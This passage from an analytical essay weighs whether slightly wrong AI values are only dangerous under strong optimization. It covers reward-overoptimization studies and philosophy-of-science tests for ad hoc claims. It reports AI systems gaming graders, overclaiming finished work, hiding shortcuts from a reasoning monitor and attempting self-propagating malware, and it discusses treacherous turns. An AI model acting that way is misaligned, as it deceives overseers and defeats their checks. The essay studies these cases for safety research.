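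Most runs declined much less. Across eight matched set-ups, writers lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run if the judge reasoned first, and 60 points if it gave only a verdict. A loss of 60 points means that the gold judge would pick the peak version over the final one about 59 per cent of the time. These averages slightly overstate the decline, because noise alone would make a run's highest score exceed its last.

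With the judges that reasoned, larger writers peaked earlier. The writer with 8 billion parameters reached its best rating at about step 130, the one with 4 billion at about step 320, and the smallest ones near the end. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect of size, as their two language models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same divergence. The two results don't strictly conflict, because one study measures optimization pressure in steps and the other in nats. But if capable models do find a judge's weaknesses sooner, a training length that was safe for one model may be too long for a more capable successor.

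Other reports describe scores separating from real performance in different kinds of work. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the reward model's score for counselling and creative writing kept climbing while results on separate tests of both got worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a model that earned points for searching, citing sources and following a format as well as for being correct. Its score and its real accuracy rose together at first, then diverged at step 1302 and stayed apart. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), true reward levelled off in two models when they began to cheat, and fell in two others. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training had strengthened the cheating, since the answers whose scores had risen during training were especially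 likely to fail an independent check.

The most complete collapse is in *ScalePRM* (2025), which used a reward model to train language models on mathematics. The models learned to end their answers with an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The reward model graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test fell to nearly zero. A few formatting rules prevented this, such as allowing only one answer per solution and nothing after it.

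*ViCo* (2026) found no collapse. It trained models to write code that reproduces a chart, for 2,000 steps, twice the usual length. The training reward and a separate score from GPT-4o rose together, and after step 1,500 the GPT-4o score fell only from 3.6 to 3.5. The reward checked the chart's structure directly, while most of the others relied on scores from a neural network. A reward with fewer errors leaves less to exploit, so we would expect this result whether or not value is fragile.

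### Do better reward models remove the peak?

Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score in the 2022 experiments. In reinforcement learning, α stayed roughly constant as the proxy grew, and β shrank. The peak is very sensitive to β. With α fixed, reducing β by a quarter raises α/β from 3 to 4, which doubles the highest gold score and moves the peak to more than seven times the divergence. But the curve has a peak whenever β is above zero, so this kind of improvement raises and delays the peak without removing it.

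Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional training data helps. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and used a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They then used each proxy to choose from up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any number of answers. This peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That growth is extremely slow, because the square root of the logarithm of 300,000 is only 1.4 times that of 600.

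They derive the same rule from a simple model in which the true scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The best of m such answers is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) better than a typical one. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so the gain from the data can't exceed about σ√(2 ln 2M). A similar argument limits the gain from a divergence of K to σ√(2K), so raising K much beyond the logarithm of M achieves little. For best-of-n, the number of candidates worth choosing from therefore grows very roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

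Raychev and colleagues likewise found that bigger judges train better writers, although declines still occurred late in training. Each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points for judges that gave only a verdict and 116 points for those that reasoned first.

They also found that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it trains a writer. Judges that reasoned first agreed more often with the gold judge about a fixed set of human stories, yet in seven of eight comparisons they produced writers with lower peak scores. One judge was 79.2 per cent accurate partway through its own training and 82.3 per cent at the end, but the earlier version trained the better writer. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out data would hold up equally well under optimization. The later results suggest that this isn't true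 when developers train the judges in different ways. In the case for value fragility, then, "slightly wrong" can't just mean wrong about few ordinary cases, because a learned standard that is wrong about fewer of them may still give worse results under optimization.

In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, if a proxy scores each answer by its expected true value given all the comparison data, then the chosen answers' average true value equals their average score, whatever rule picks them. Raising the average score therefore can't lower the average true value, and quality levels off once the data give no more information about which answers are better. Limited knowledge of what people want thus explains why quality stops rising, but not why it falls. It falls because real proxies are overconfident about unusual answers, giving them scores that the data don't support.

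*From Curiosity to Caution* applies a version of this. Its method estimates how uncertain the reward model is about each answer and subtracts that from the score, so an answer the model is unsure about needs a very high score to be chosen. On the same mathematics problems where ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse, this method kept improving as the number of candidates grew. The evolving penalties for counselling and writing also let quality improve for much longer and reach a higher peak. Neither result can establish that the peak has gone, because a test over a limited range can't rule out a peak further out.

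Developers can also replace the reward model during optimization. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh judgements, would add β × d × ln k to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds would therefore add the same amount. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first.

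### Signs in deployed systems

Nobody outside the AI companies can vary the optimization pressure on a commercial model, so the evidence about these models is less direct. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, draws on its author's work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often claimed to have finished large tasks when they had skipped the harder parts. They also cheated on very difficult tasks without making this clear. In the author's experience, AIs are improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. The work often misled a second copy of the model that was asked to review it. Runs that involved cheating could get less done and still receive better reviews.

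The author's explanation is that graders can't reliably tell good work from work that only looks good, so training on hard-to-check tasks rewards appearance. This fits the experiments well, with appearance as the proxy and usefulness as the goal. If the explanation is right, appearance and usefulness have already diverged in widely used products.

But the essay is one person's account of unusually demanding use, and nobody varied the amount of training. In the one comparison between models, the author found the later Opus 4.6 less prone to stopping early and overselling than Opus 4.5. If further training simply widened the gap, the newer model should have been worse. Anthropic may have improved its grading in the meantime, or a larger memory may have let the model work longer before the problems began. The author thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that these particular problems will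 be greatly reduced within a year, but expects similar ones to persist on the tasks that are hardest to check.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer (results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026). During training, terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the penalty was assigned without access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

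On one reading, this is a measured case of Goodhart's law at a leading company. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but it partly measured talk about shortcuts, and continued training improved the measurement while the behaviour got worse. The comparison run fairly clearly shows that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra cheating, which ordinary training on tasks with exploitable tests can also produce. The quoted figures cover only the start and end of the run, so they can't show whether the penalty helped at first. The restricted claim predicts an early gain followed by a loss, but this case is evidence only that the proxy diverged from the goal.

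### Poor answers and worthless worlds

The predicted pattern of early gain and later loss has appeared in stories, mathematics, counselling and robot arms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls it remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. This supports the restricted claim, because objectives learned from examples worked well under light optimization but failed under stronger optimization.

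However, Goodhart's law, a much milder idea, predicts the same pattern. The restricted claim is that the result will be nearly worthless, so the size of the loss matters more than its existence. Most of the losses were modest. The story writers typically ended slightly below their best, and the robots, taken together, still did better with heavy selection than with none. Under the fitted curve for best-of-n, a model would need an impractically large number of candidates to lose all its gains.

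The mathematics models that scored full marks with almost no correct answers are the closest thing to the disaster Yudkowsky described, because their work was practically worthless by the true measure. But a mathematical answer, like a telephone number, is useless if it contains any error, whereas a story with a weak ending is still partly good. The experiments therefore can't establish how fragile value is in general, because the size of the loss depends on the goal the researchers chose. The collapse was also easy to reverse, because the researchers had a separate test of accuracy and could stop the training when they liked.

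A gold score also differs from human approval. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out a second source of error, the difference between what people's ratings reward and what they want. In the story-writing study, the gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79 per cent of human stories, but we don't know how often it would agree with readers about stories written to score well with a judge. When another large model compared the two kinds of writer, it chose the kind the gold judge favoured in only 42 of 80 cases. In one set-up, 94 per cent of the stories from a highly rated writer began with the same line. The gold judge could not detect this repetition because it compared only two stories at a time. This is a small instance of Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom: each story may deserve its rating, but a book of them would badly disappoint a reader. Gold scores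 may therefore hide some losses and exaggerate others.

These studies also mostly vary how hard a system searches while holding its capabilities fixed. The robot chose among more movements but never acquired a new tool. Yudkowsky and Soares worry chiefly about options that nobody has had before, and we can't learn about those from a curve fitted to more samples from the same model. Longer training comes a little closer to producing such options, as when the mathematics models discovered the trick of adding a solved problem, but those models were still only writing text for a grader.

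Finally, these experiments optimize against an outside score. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the language model has no access to the score. Value fragility is about an agent whose own values are slightly wrong. The experiments still count as evidence about it if, as Turner and Wentworth's formulation suggests, all it takes is a flawed ranking and a process that picks whatever ranks highest. But an agent might treat its own judgement as fallible and hesitate over a strange plan that it rated very highly, an approach similar to the cautious scoring method. That would protect it only from errors it could suspect, so it would not help the mind without boredom, which has no doubts about repetition.

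## Was the restriction to strong optimization added to save the claim?

If value fragility applies only under strong optimization, its defenders can keep the claim while accepting that language models behave well. The restriction could be what they always meant, or an excuse they found after the models turned out better than expected. Philosophers of science call a change to a theory ad hoc when people make it only to escape a contrary result, and several have tried to define this more exactly.

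### What makes a change ad hoc

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientists may add a hypothesis to a theory in trouble only if the addition makes the theory more testable. In the 1840s Uranus kept straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier defended the laws by proposing an unseen planet and calculating where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Blaming an undetectable influence would have protected the laws just as well, but nobody could have checked that explanation.

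Popper's rule puts any restriction at a disadvantage, because a narrower claim is harder to refute. "All swans are white" rules out black swans everywhere, while "all European swans are white" rules them out only in Europe. A restriction therefore has to add new content to make up for the content it removes.

In 1970, Imre Lakatos called a change to a theory progressive if the new version predicts something the old one didn't, and some of those predictions come true. Otherwise the theory is degenerating. He distinguished three ways a change can be ad hoc. It may predict nothing new. Its new predictions may all fail to find support, as happened with Le Verrier's later proposal of a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which nobody ever found. Or it may predict correctly but have no connection with the ideas that guide the rest of the theory.

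Jarrett Leplin's 1975 analysis is the most detailed of the three. Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, lists its five conditions, all of which a hypothesis must meet to count as ad hoc:

- *Experimental anomaly*: it removes a conflict between the theory and some result.
- *Justification*: nothing except that result supports it.
- *Tentativeness*: nobody has enough evidence to accept or reject it.
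- *Consistency*: it fits with accepted theory.
- *Non-fundamentality*: the theory has other, related problems, which suggest that it needs replacing with something deeper.

Votsis thinks the project is misguided because scientists don't share a single concept of ad hocness. The history of physics gives some support to this view. An experiment in 1887 failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then suggested that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Many people, including Popper, called this ad hoc, but it was testable. In 1932 Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike tested it with an apparatus whose two arms had different lengths, and they didn't find the effect that shrinkage alone would have produced.

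There is no agreed definition, but these accounts suggest three questions to ask about a restriction: whether anyone stated it before the contrary evidence came in, whether anything else supports it, and whether it leads to new predictions. The third depends on what we can learn about strong systems from weak ones, which is a large subject. The other two are mostly questions about what people wrote and why.

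### Newton and the psychic

Newtonian mechanics is a restricted theory that nobody complains about. Newton took an object's momentum to be its mass times its velocity, but in Einstein's theory of relativity the momentum is

mass × velocity ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At low speeds Newton's figure is too small by a fraction of about v²/2c². For a satellite in low orbit, that is about three parts in ten billion. At a tenth of the speed of light the error is half a per cent, and at nine tenths it is 56 per cent. So physicists know where Newton's laws fail and by how much, and the theory that gives the limit also explains it.

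A psychic who reads minds successfully at home but fails in a laboratory might explain that the power vanishes when sceptics watch. The psychic gives no law for this restriction, so we don't know how many sceptics it takes, whether a hidden camera counts, or whether a mild doubter has half the effect. The psychic can decide all of this after seeing each result. A psychic who said that every sceptic in the room halves the rate of correct guesses would be making a much better claim, even if it was false.

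Timing does not explain the difference between these two cases. Newton never said that his laws held only at low speeds. That limit is sound even though physicists added it more than two centuries later, after experiments on fast electrons had begun to show departures from his mechanics. A psychic can easily say before the first test that the powers fail around sceptics, and the restriction would still be worthless. Stating a restriction early rules out only the suspicion that somebody invented it to deal with a particular piece of evidence.

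### Smiling faces, from 2006

The relevant record on value fragility starts with a dispute over a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that these machines would want people to be happy. Yudkowsky asked, in a draft chapter circulated in 2006, whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

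In *Two draft papers*, an exchange on several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognition system more accurate than a human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. He added that he had since improved the plan so that the machine would keep updating its model of happiness, guided by whether people agreed with it.

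Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, answered the next day with an argument about power. A young AI can't tile the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody can correct it for doing so. Once it is a superintelligence "it's too late", because a vast number of molecular smiles outweighs the programmers' frowns. The argument works only if the AI does nothing alarming while it is weak, since the programmers would otherwise notice.

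Yudkowsky made this explicit in *Magical Categories* in August 2008. He argued that if Hibbard conveyed exactly which human expressions count as smiles, the AI "would appear to work correctly during its childhood", when it was too weak to get smiles except by pleasing its programmers. Once it had superintelligence and its own nanotechnology, it would take people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start making copies. He thought the improved plan would fail too, since the AI could mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes.

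This is the restricted claim in most respects, written twelve years before GPT-3. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, told the story again for a general audience. At first the AI makes real people smile, "it looks like everything is okay", and experiments seem to confirm the method. He also wrote that the algorithms of the time were not smart enough to exhibit most of the difficulties he foresaw. He returned to the scenario over nearly a decade, so a defender who cites it today isn't relying on a stray remark.

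A commenter on the 2008 essay argued that if an AI wanted as many smiles as possible, the few it could get by pleasing its programmers would be trivial compared with the number it could make later. It would then behave well mainly to win trust until it no longer needed it. An AI might therefore behave well early on either because it has no better option yet or because it is pretending. Only the first explanation belongs to the restricted claim. The second would apply equally to an AI whose goals had nothing to do with human values.

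### Genies and wider options

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* begins the parable of the burning building by sorting genies into three kinds: those that will safely do what you should have wished for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". It never returns to the weak kind, but setting that kind apart limits the argument to powerful genies. It also describes worse outcomes at higher levels of power, where the genie might throw the mother out of the solar system.

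The Outcome Pump can optimize weakly or strongly, because its owner sets the probability that time resets after each outcome. An outcome's final probability is proportional to its ordinary probability times its chance of avoiding a reset. Suppose a firefighter has a 10 per cent chance of carrying the mother 30 metres away, an explosion has a one-in-a-million chance of throwing her 100 metres, and otherwise she stays inside. The owner prefers greater distances, so an explosion never causes a reset, a rescue avoids one with probability w, and staying inside avoids one with probability w².

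With w at one in a thousand, the firefighter saves her 98 per cent of the time. With w at one in 100 million, the explosion is 99.9 per cent certain. So a pump with the same flawed goal usually saves her when it pushes gently but almost certainly kills her when it pushes hard. Even the gentler setting isn't entirely safe, because it makes the explosion about 10,000 times likelier than it was. Yudkowsky himself didn't conclude that the danger depends on how hard the pump pushes. He put the pump among the genies for which no wish is safe.

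The fullest statement comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote extensively about AI. Arbital's *Context disaster* defines a failure in which the same goal has good results with few options and bad results with many. Let V be the true value of what happens, with zero standing for never having run the AI, and let U be the AI's own valuation. The failure occurs when

V > 0 for the best policy by U among few options

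V < 0 for the best policy by U among many options

The AI can gain the extra options through greater intelligence or new material resources. When the programmers first run the system, both they and the AI expect good results. In the deceptive variant, which Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn, only the programmers expect this. The definition also sets a demanding standard for failure, since V falls below zero only if the world would have been better off without the AI.

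Arbital illustrates this with another AI that wants smiles, but its early development goes less smoothly than in the 2008 essay. At first it earns smiles by doing its tasks well. Then it gains control of some simple robots, discovers tickling, and has to be reprogrammed. Later it works out that heroin would count as happiness, foresees that the programmers would object, and keeps quiet. Under this version of the prediction, weak systems can misbehave in minor ways that their makers can fix. *Edge instantiation*, an entry that Yudkowsky last edited in March 2016, describes the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be a strange extreme. It likewise calls the problem "much less severe" in less advanced agents, and warns that patches for its early, milder forms will later stop working.

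Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* argues that the danger grows as an AI becomes more powerful, because the AI searches more possibilities and can find and magnify smaller flaws. The table shows how these texts and two others handled the restriction.

| Text | Limited to powerful systems? | Good results from weaker ones? | Where the danger begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2006 email | Yes | Implied | Superintelligence |
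| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) | Yes, in passing | Not discussed | Not given |
| *Magical Categories* (2008) | Yes | Predicted | Superintelligence with its own nanotechnology |
| *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not given |
| *Value is Fragile* (2009) | Not stated | Not discussed | Not given |
| *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) | Yes | Predicted | Enough intelligence to invent nanotechnology |
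| *Edge instantiation* (2016) | Mostly | Milder failures | "Advanced agents", with no level given |
| *Context disaster* | Yes | Predicted, with small failures | A wider set of options, with no size given |
| *Goodhart's Curse* | By degree | Not discussed | Not given |

The last column is the weakest part of the record. Nanotechnology is a point in a story, and a reader can't tell from it what to expect of a system far beyond a child but short of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had proposed a scale in *Measuring Optimization Power*, three months before *Value is Fragile*, and he could have used it to mark where the danger begins, at least in simple cases. He didn't, and defenders of the claim still haven't said what level of optimization is dangerous in real systems.

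The restriction in these texts is also mainly about the AI's options. The young AI behaves well because it can get smiles only by pleasing people, and the texts don't suggest that its search is weak. A defender today can cite several of these passages to support the claim that chatbots have few ways of affecting the world. Apart from *Goodhart's Curse*, the texts offer much less support for the claim that chatbots don't search very hard.

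### What critics find in the same texts

The first evidence against this reading is that *Value is Fragile* never states that its claim applies only to powerful optimizers. Defenders can answer that it is about which goal system shapes the future, and that a weak system wouldn't shape the future at all. That is a natural way to read it, but then readers are supplying the restriction. It also doesn't follow that weak systems with slightly wrong values will do well, since they might do small amounts of harm.

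*Moving Too Fast*, a paper on ad hoc hypotheses, defines a hypothesis as ad hoc if contrary evidence leads scientists to accept it even though it doesn't follow from the core of their theory, their background assumptions and that evidence. Suppose the core of value fragility is that strong optimization for slightly wrong values ruins the world. If language models have slightly wrong values and the world is not ruined, then nothing is optimizing the world strongly for those values. The hypothesis that the models optimize weakly would therefore not be ad hoc. But if the core is that any AI with slightly wrong values does ruinous damage, the same evidence implies only that something is wrong with the theory, and weak optimization is one guess among several about what. So whether the restriction is ad hoc depends on how one reads Yudkowsky's claim, which he didn't state precisely.

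Some of Yudkowsky's other arguments predict failure without strong optimization. In *Magical Categories*, he retold a story, which he warned might not be true, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, and it classified 100 new photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. It failed because the setting had changed, and no search was involved. Yudkowsky similarly wrote on Arbital that an AI trained to do good on some problems may do the wrong thing on a very different one.

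If this had been the whole argument, language models would be evidence against it. People give the models new kinds of problems every day, and the models' understanding of what people value usually carries over. Critics read Yudkowsky's attack on Hibbard as a prediction that learned concepts would be superficial. On that reading, a network trained to recognize happiness would learn only what a smile looks like, just as the army's network had learned only what a cloudy day looks like. Deep learning then produced networks that learn subtle concepts from examples, including faces and much of ordinary morality.

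The critics have good evidence for this reading. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", because no training data given to a young AI could fully mark out a category like "good". He also ridiculed the idea of producing a chess player by training a neural network on won and lost games. By 2016 DeepMind had trained a network to play Go, first on human games and then by having it play itself. Without looking ahead, it won 85 per cent of its games against a program of strong amateur standard.

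Yudkowsky's 2011 paper exists in two versions. The short one, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, is about machines that improve themselves until they are superintelligent. It recommends detailed learning from human values, which suggests he didn't think such learning must fail. The long one, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, returns to Hibbard's plan. In it, Yudkowsky imagined training an AI on as many as a million pictures, some of them showing smiling people. He argued that if none of the pictures shows a tiny molecular smiley face, we can't assume the simplest rule fitting them will exclude every such object the AI might manufacture. He added that excluding these objects wouldn't help much, because the AI would still fill the galaxy with smiling human faces.

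Defenders rely on that last step, and on the distinction between knowing human values and caring about them. They say that making as many smiles as possible is a terrible goal, even for a machine that recognizes smiles perfectly. The 2008 essay had allowed for "a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face" among the things the machine might make, so good pictures of faces don't contradict it.

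The critics reply that this changes the subject. Hibbard wanted to train a model of happiness before the AI became powerful and then use that model as its goal. Whether that training would work doesn't depend on what a superintelligence might later come to understand while pursuing something else. If networks can learn happiness itself, and not just smiles, Hibbard's plan looks better than Yudkowsky allowed.

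Both sides are partly right, because Yudkowsky made two arguments. His first was that examples wouldn't convey the intended concept, and here he was too pessimistic. Even defenders have conceded that the AI of 2022 picked up vague human concepts far better than he expected. Hibbard was close to the truth about recognition, since a current chatbot can easily tell a molecular picture of a smile from a happy person. Yudkowsky's second argument was that a powerful system would find something absurd that satisfied whatever concept it had learned. A good record on ordinary examples doesn't refute this, as Hibbard's critics pointed out from the start. Hibbard later complained in the *Two draft papers* exchange that Yudkowsky had demonstrated no general problem, only examples that "fail trivially". That was fair in 2006, when Yudkowsky's evidence was a parable and a thought experiment.

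### Was it stated in time?

The idea that flawed goals do their worst damage only in powerful systems is older than language models. The passages from 2006 and 2008 can't be a response even to the image recognition breakthroughs of the early 2010s, which came later. The Arbital entries and the 2015 essay came after those breakthroughs but before anyone had a chatbot like ChatGPT. People had also objected to the restriction before such chatbots existed. On Arbital, *Context disaster* answers the philosopher John Danaher, who worried that no amount of testing could count against the theory. The note that Yudkowsky added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2024 is too late to be evidence about timing, but the earlier texts are enough without it.

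However, Yudkowsky's early claim isn't quite the one defenders now need. An AI whose goal is smiles leaves out nearly everything people care about, and while it is weak it is useful only because people smile when it helps them. The early texts therefore show that a badly wrong goal can look fine in a weak system. The restricted claim says the same of a nearly right goal, but Yudkowsky's examples of near misses, such as the mind without boredom, all come from the essay that doesn't limit the claim to strong optimization. It was readers who extended the early claim to nearly right goals. The extension is reasonable, because if a gross error can stay hidden in a weak system, a slight one presumably can too.

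The restriction predates GPT-4, so nobody invented it to explain GPT-4 away. The more serious complaint is that Yudkowsky also made a prediction about superficial concepts that he did not restrict to strong optimization. Defenders who quote only the passages about childhood make his record look better than it was.

### Does anything else support it?

Support for the restriction comes partly from people who had no interest in defending value fragility. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and the decision analysts who described the optimizer's curse in 2006 were thinking of ordinary choices in business and government. The curse is that the option with the highest estimated value is usually worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average.

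Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example of the harm this can do. Five options are worth $10 each, and the estimates of them are typically off by $2. Five others each lose $20, but are so hard to judge that the estimates are typically off by $100. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, someone who picks the option with the highest estimate has about a 90 per cent chance of choosing a losing one. They would lose about $17 on average, compared with $5 if they chose at random.

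With only one option of each kind, the chance of choosing the bad one is 38 per cent and the expected loss is about $1.50. So comparing two options does better than choosing at random, and comparing ten does much worse. The chooser's judgement is the same in both cases, but with more options there are more chances that a badly judged one will look very good. This pattern has to occur for the restricted claim to hold, and here it occurs in a problem with no AI in it.

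Under Leplin's justification condition, a hypothesis is ad hoc only if nothing supports it except the result it explains away. The restriction to strong optimization has other support, so it isn't ad hoc in his sense. Lakatos's complaint about patches unconnected to a theory's guiding ideas doesn't apply either, since the thought that powerful search finds unusual outcomes was central to Yudkowsky's argument from the beginning. The psychic has no comparable support, because no independent finding about minds suggests that one person's doubt should block another's perception.

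The restriction to strong optimization still has far less support than relativity gives for restricting Newton's laws to low speeds. Arbital admits that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse "in a convincing way". Kwa and colleagues later supplied some of them, but proxies differ in how often they make enormous errors and in whether those errors are independent of true value. We can calculate the error in Newton's laws from one formula and a speed, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a language model's learned values.

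These grounds would exist even if value were robust. They give us good reason to expect that, if slightly wrong values are ruinous, we will find out under strong optimization, but no reason to think that such values are ruinous.

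## Can evidence from weaker systems count for or against the restricted claim?

The restricted claim makes its most distinctive predictions about systems nobody has built. Critics say evidence therefore can't count for or against it. Defenders reply that a warning can be true and important even if nobody can safely test it first. How much we can learn from weaker systems depends partly on what each side expected of them.

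### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the fullest version of the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer. Barnett also made the 2023 argument from GPT-4.

They ask that the theory behind the forecast also predict something about earlier systems. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof, but a theory that makes testable predictions only about future superintelligences is, in their words, "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AIs every day in situations absent from the training data, often giving the AIs new tools, and hardly anyone catches an AI plotting to kill everybody.

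Yudkowsky and Soares think this good behaviour reveals little, because developers trained the models to act friendly and many different goals could lead a system to act that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same argument could be made about anybody. In their example, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone, but the second explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

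Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would get such capable models to behave in a friendly way, yet said after each surprise that their theories had always been compatible with it. They don't decide whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had been vague from the start, but they think the result is the same either way.

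This is too harsh on one point, because Yudkowsky's stories about an AI that wants smiles did predict good behaviour from weak systems. But people who think value is robust also predicted this, so the good behaviour doesn't favour either view.

The essay mainly addresses a different thesis, that training gives AIs alien drives. Barnett and colleagues argue that the known misbehaviour of AIs, such as antisemitism and flattery, resembles that of humans. S.K., who published a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, cites GPT-4o's odd fixation on spirals as a counterexample. This dispute matters little for value fragility, which concerns minds whose values are close to human values but slightly different. The charge of unfalsifiability matters more, because the restricted claim by definition predicts no failure under weak optimization.

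S.K. also replies that no present model could survive without people or take over the world. A model that tried would gain nothing, so we can't infer much from the fact that none has tried. This explains the absence of serious attempts well, but it explains the rarity of clumsy ones less well, since an early version of Claude Opus 4 did try to write self-propagating malware.

In January 2026, a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter argued that some dangers will not appear, or will be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. The commenter thought it silly to answer a logical argument about such systems by citing a lack of empirical evidence, and added that when researchers do produce bad behaviour in an experiment, sceptics dismiss the set-up as artificial.

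The complaint that the set-ups are artificial is fair, since an experiment designed to show that something can happen has to make it happen. But a logical argument is only as strong as its premises, and we can't work out by logic alone how likely training is to produce ruinous values.

### Impossible to test, or too late to test?

The restricted claim is falsifiable in the strict sense, because some possible observations would contradict it. If somebody built a superintelligence with slightly wrong values and let it reshape the world, and people who understood the result judged it splendid, that would be strong evidence against the claim. But this test would expose everyone to the danger in question. Similarly, an engineer can make a testable claim that a dam will burst when the water reaches a certain height, but filling the reservoir to test it would endanger the people living below.

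Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls one form of this difficulty the King Lear problem. In Shakespeare's play, Lear gives up his throne to the two daughters who flatter him, and they show their contempt as soon as they hold power. While he was deciding, he could observe only how they treated a king. Similarly, developers can observe an AI while they can modify it or shut it down, but they need to know how it will act once they can't. Karnofsky sees no straightforward way to test that in advance. An AI that could tell the two situations apart might behave differently in them.

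Lear's daughters were lying, but the restricted claim doesn't require deception. An honest daughter might love her father and govern well while she had little money and few soldiers. With a large army, she might ruin the kingdom by pursuing a slightly mistaken idea of its good. Even a perfect lie detector would not have warned Lear about her. Karnofsky suggests research into reading an AI's internal workings as a remedy for deception, but it would help here only if researchers could also work out what the AI's values imply in situations it has never faced.

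Defenders of the restricted claim can fairly say that it is testable but dangerous to test, though that is no reason to believe it. If nobody can check a claim directly, its support has to come from related claims that can be checked. For example, engineers can judge a dam's strength by testing samples of its concrete, and forecasts of the death toll from a nuclear war draw on what single bombs have done.

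Some defenders of MIRI reply that an outcome is often easier to predict than the path to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, we can be nearly certain that it will decay within an hour, though we can't say when. One critic answered, in an online discussion of MIRI's forecasts, that knowing the outcome usually tells you something about the path too. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will see it beforehand, even without knowing its colour. The atom example also supports the critic, because the same half-life implies that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, which physicists can check by counting decays.

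Yudkowsky and Soares expect little help from early tests because of a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it could do both. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work on the first try after it.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason for such a sharp division. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and correct them. They say that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds the sharp division unexplained. He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming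 a sudden leap in machine intelligence, like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. Without a leap, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer. But Kraus thinks it is far too early for sceptics to say they have won the argument.

Even if power grows smoothly, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity. Smooth growth would, however, make that system more similar to the last one that couldn't. S.K. warns that this similarity may not be enough, citing *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an intermediate generation of AI goes wrong and nobody notices because it no longer reasons in readable text.

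We can learn a good deal from weak systems about the effects of a harder search, but much less about the effects of new options. In the railway junction example, the chance of a crash relative to that of the best outcome grew by a factor of about 2.7 for every ten units of power. Someone who counted crashes at powers of 30 and 50 could have predicted the collapse before power reached 100. But if the switches had allowed only safe settings until somebody installed a new one, the earlier record would have contained no crashes.

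### Having the evidence both ways

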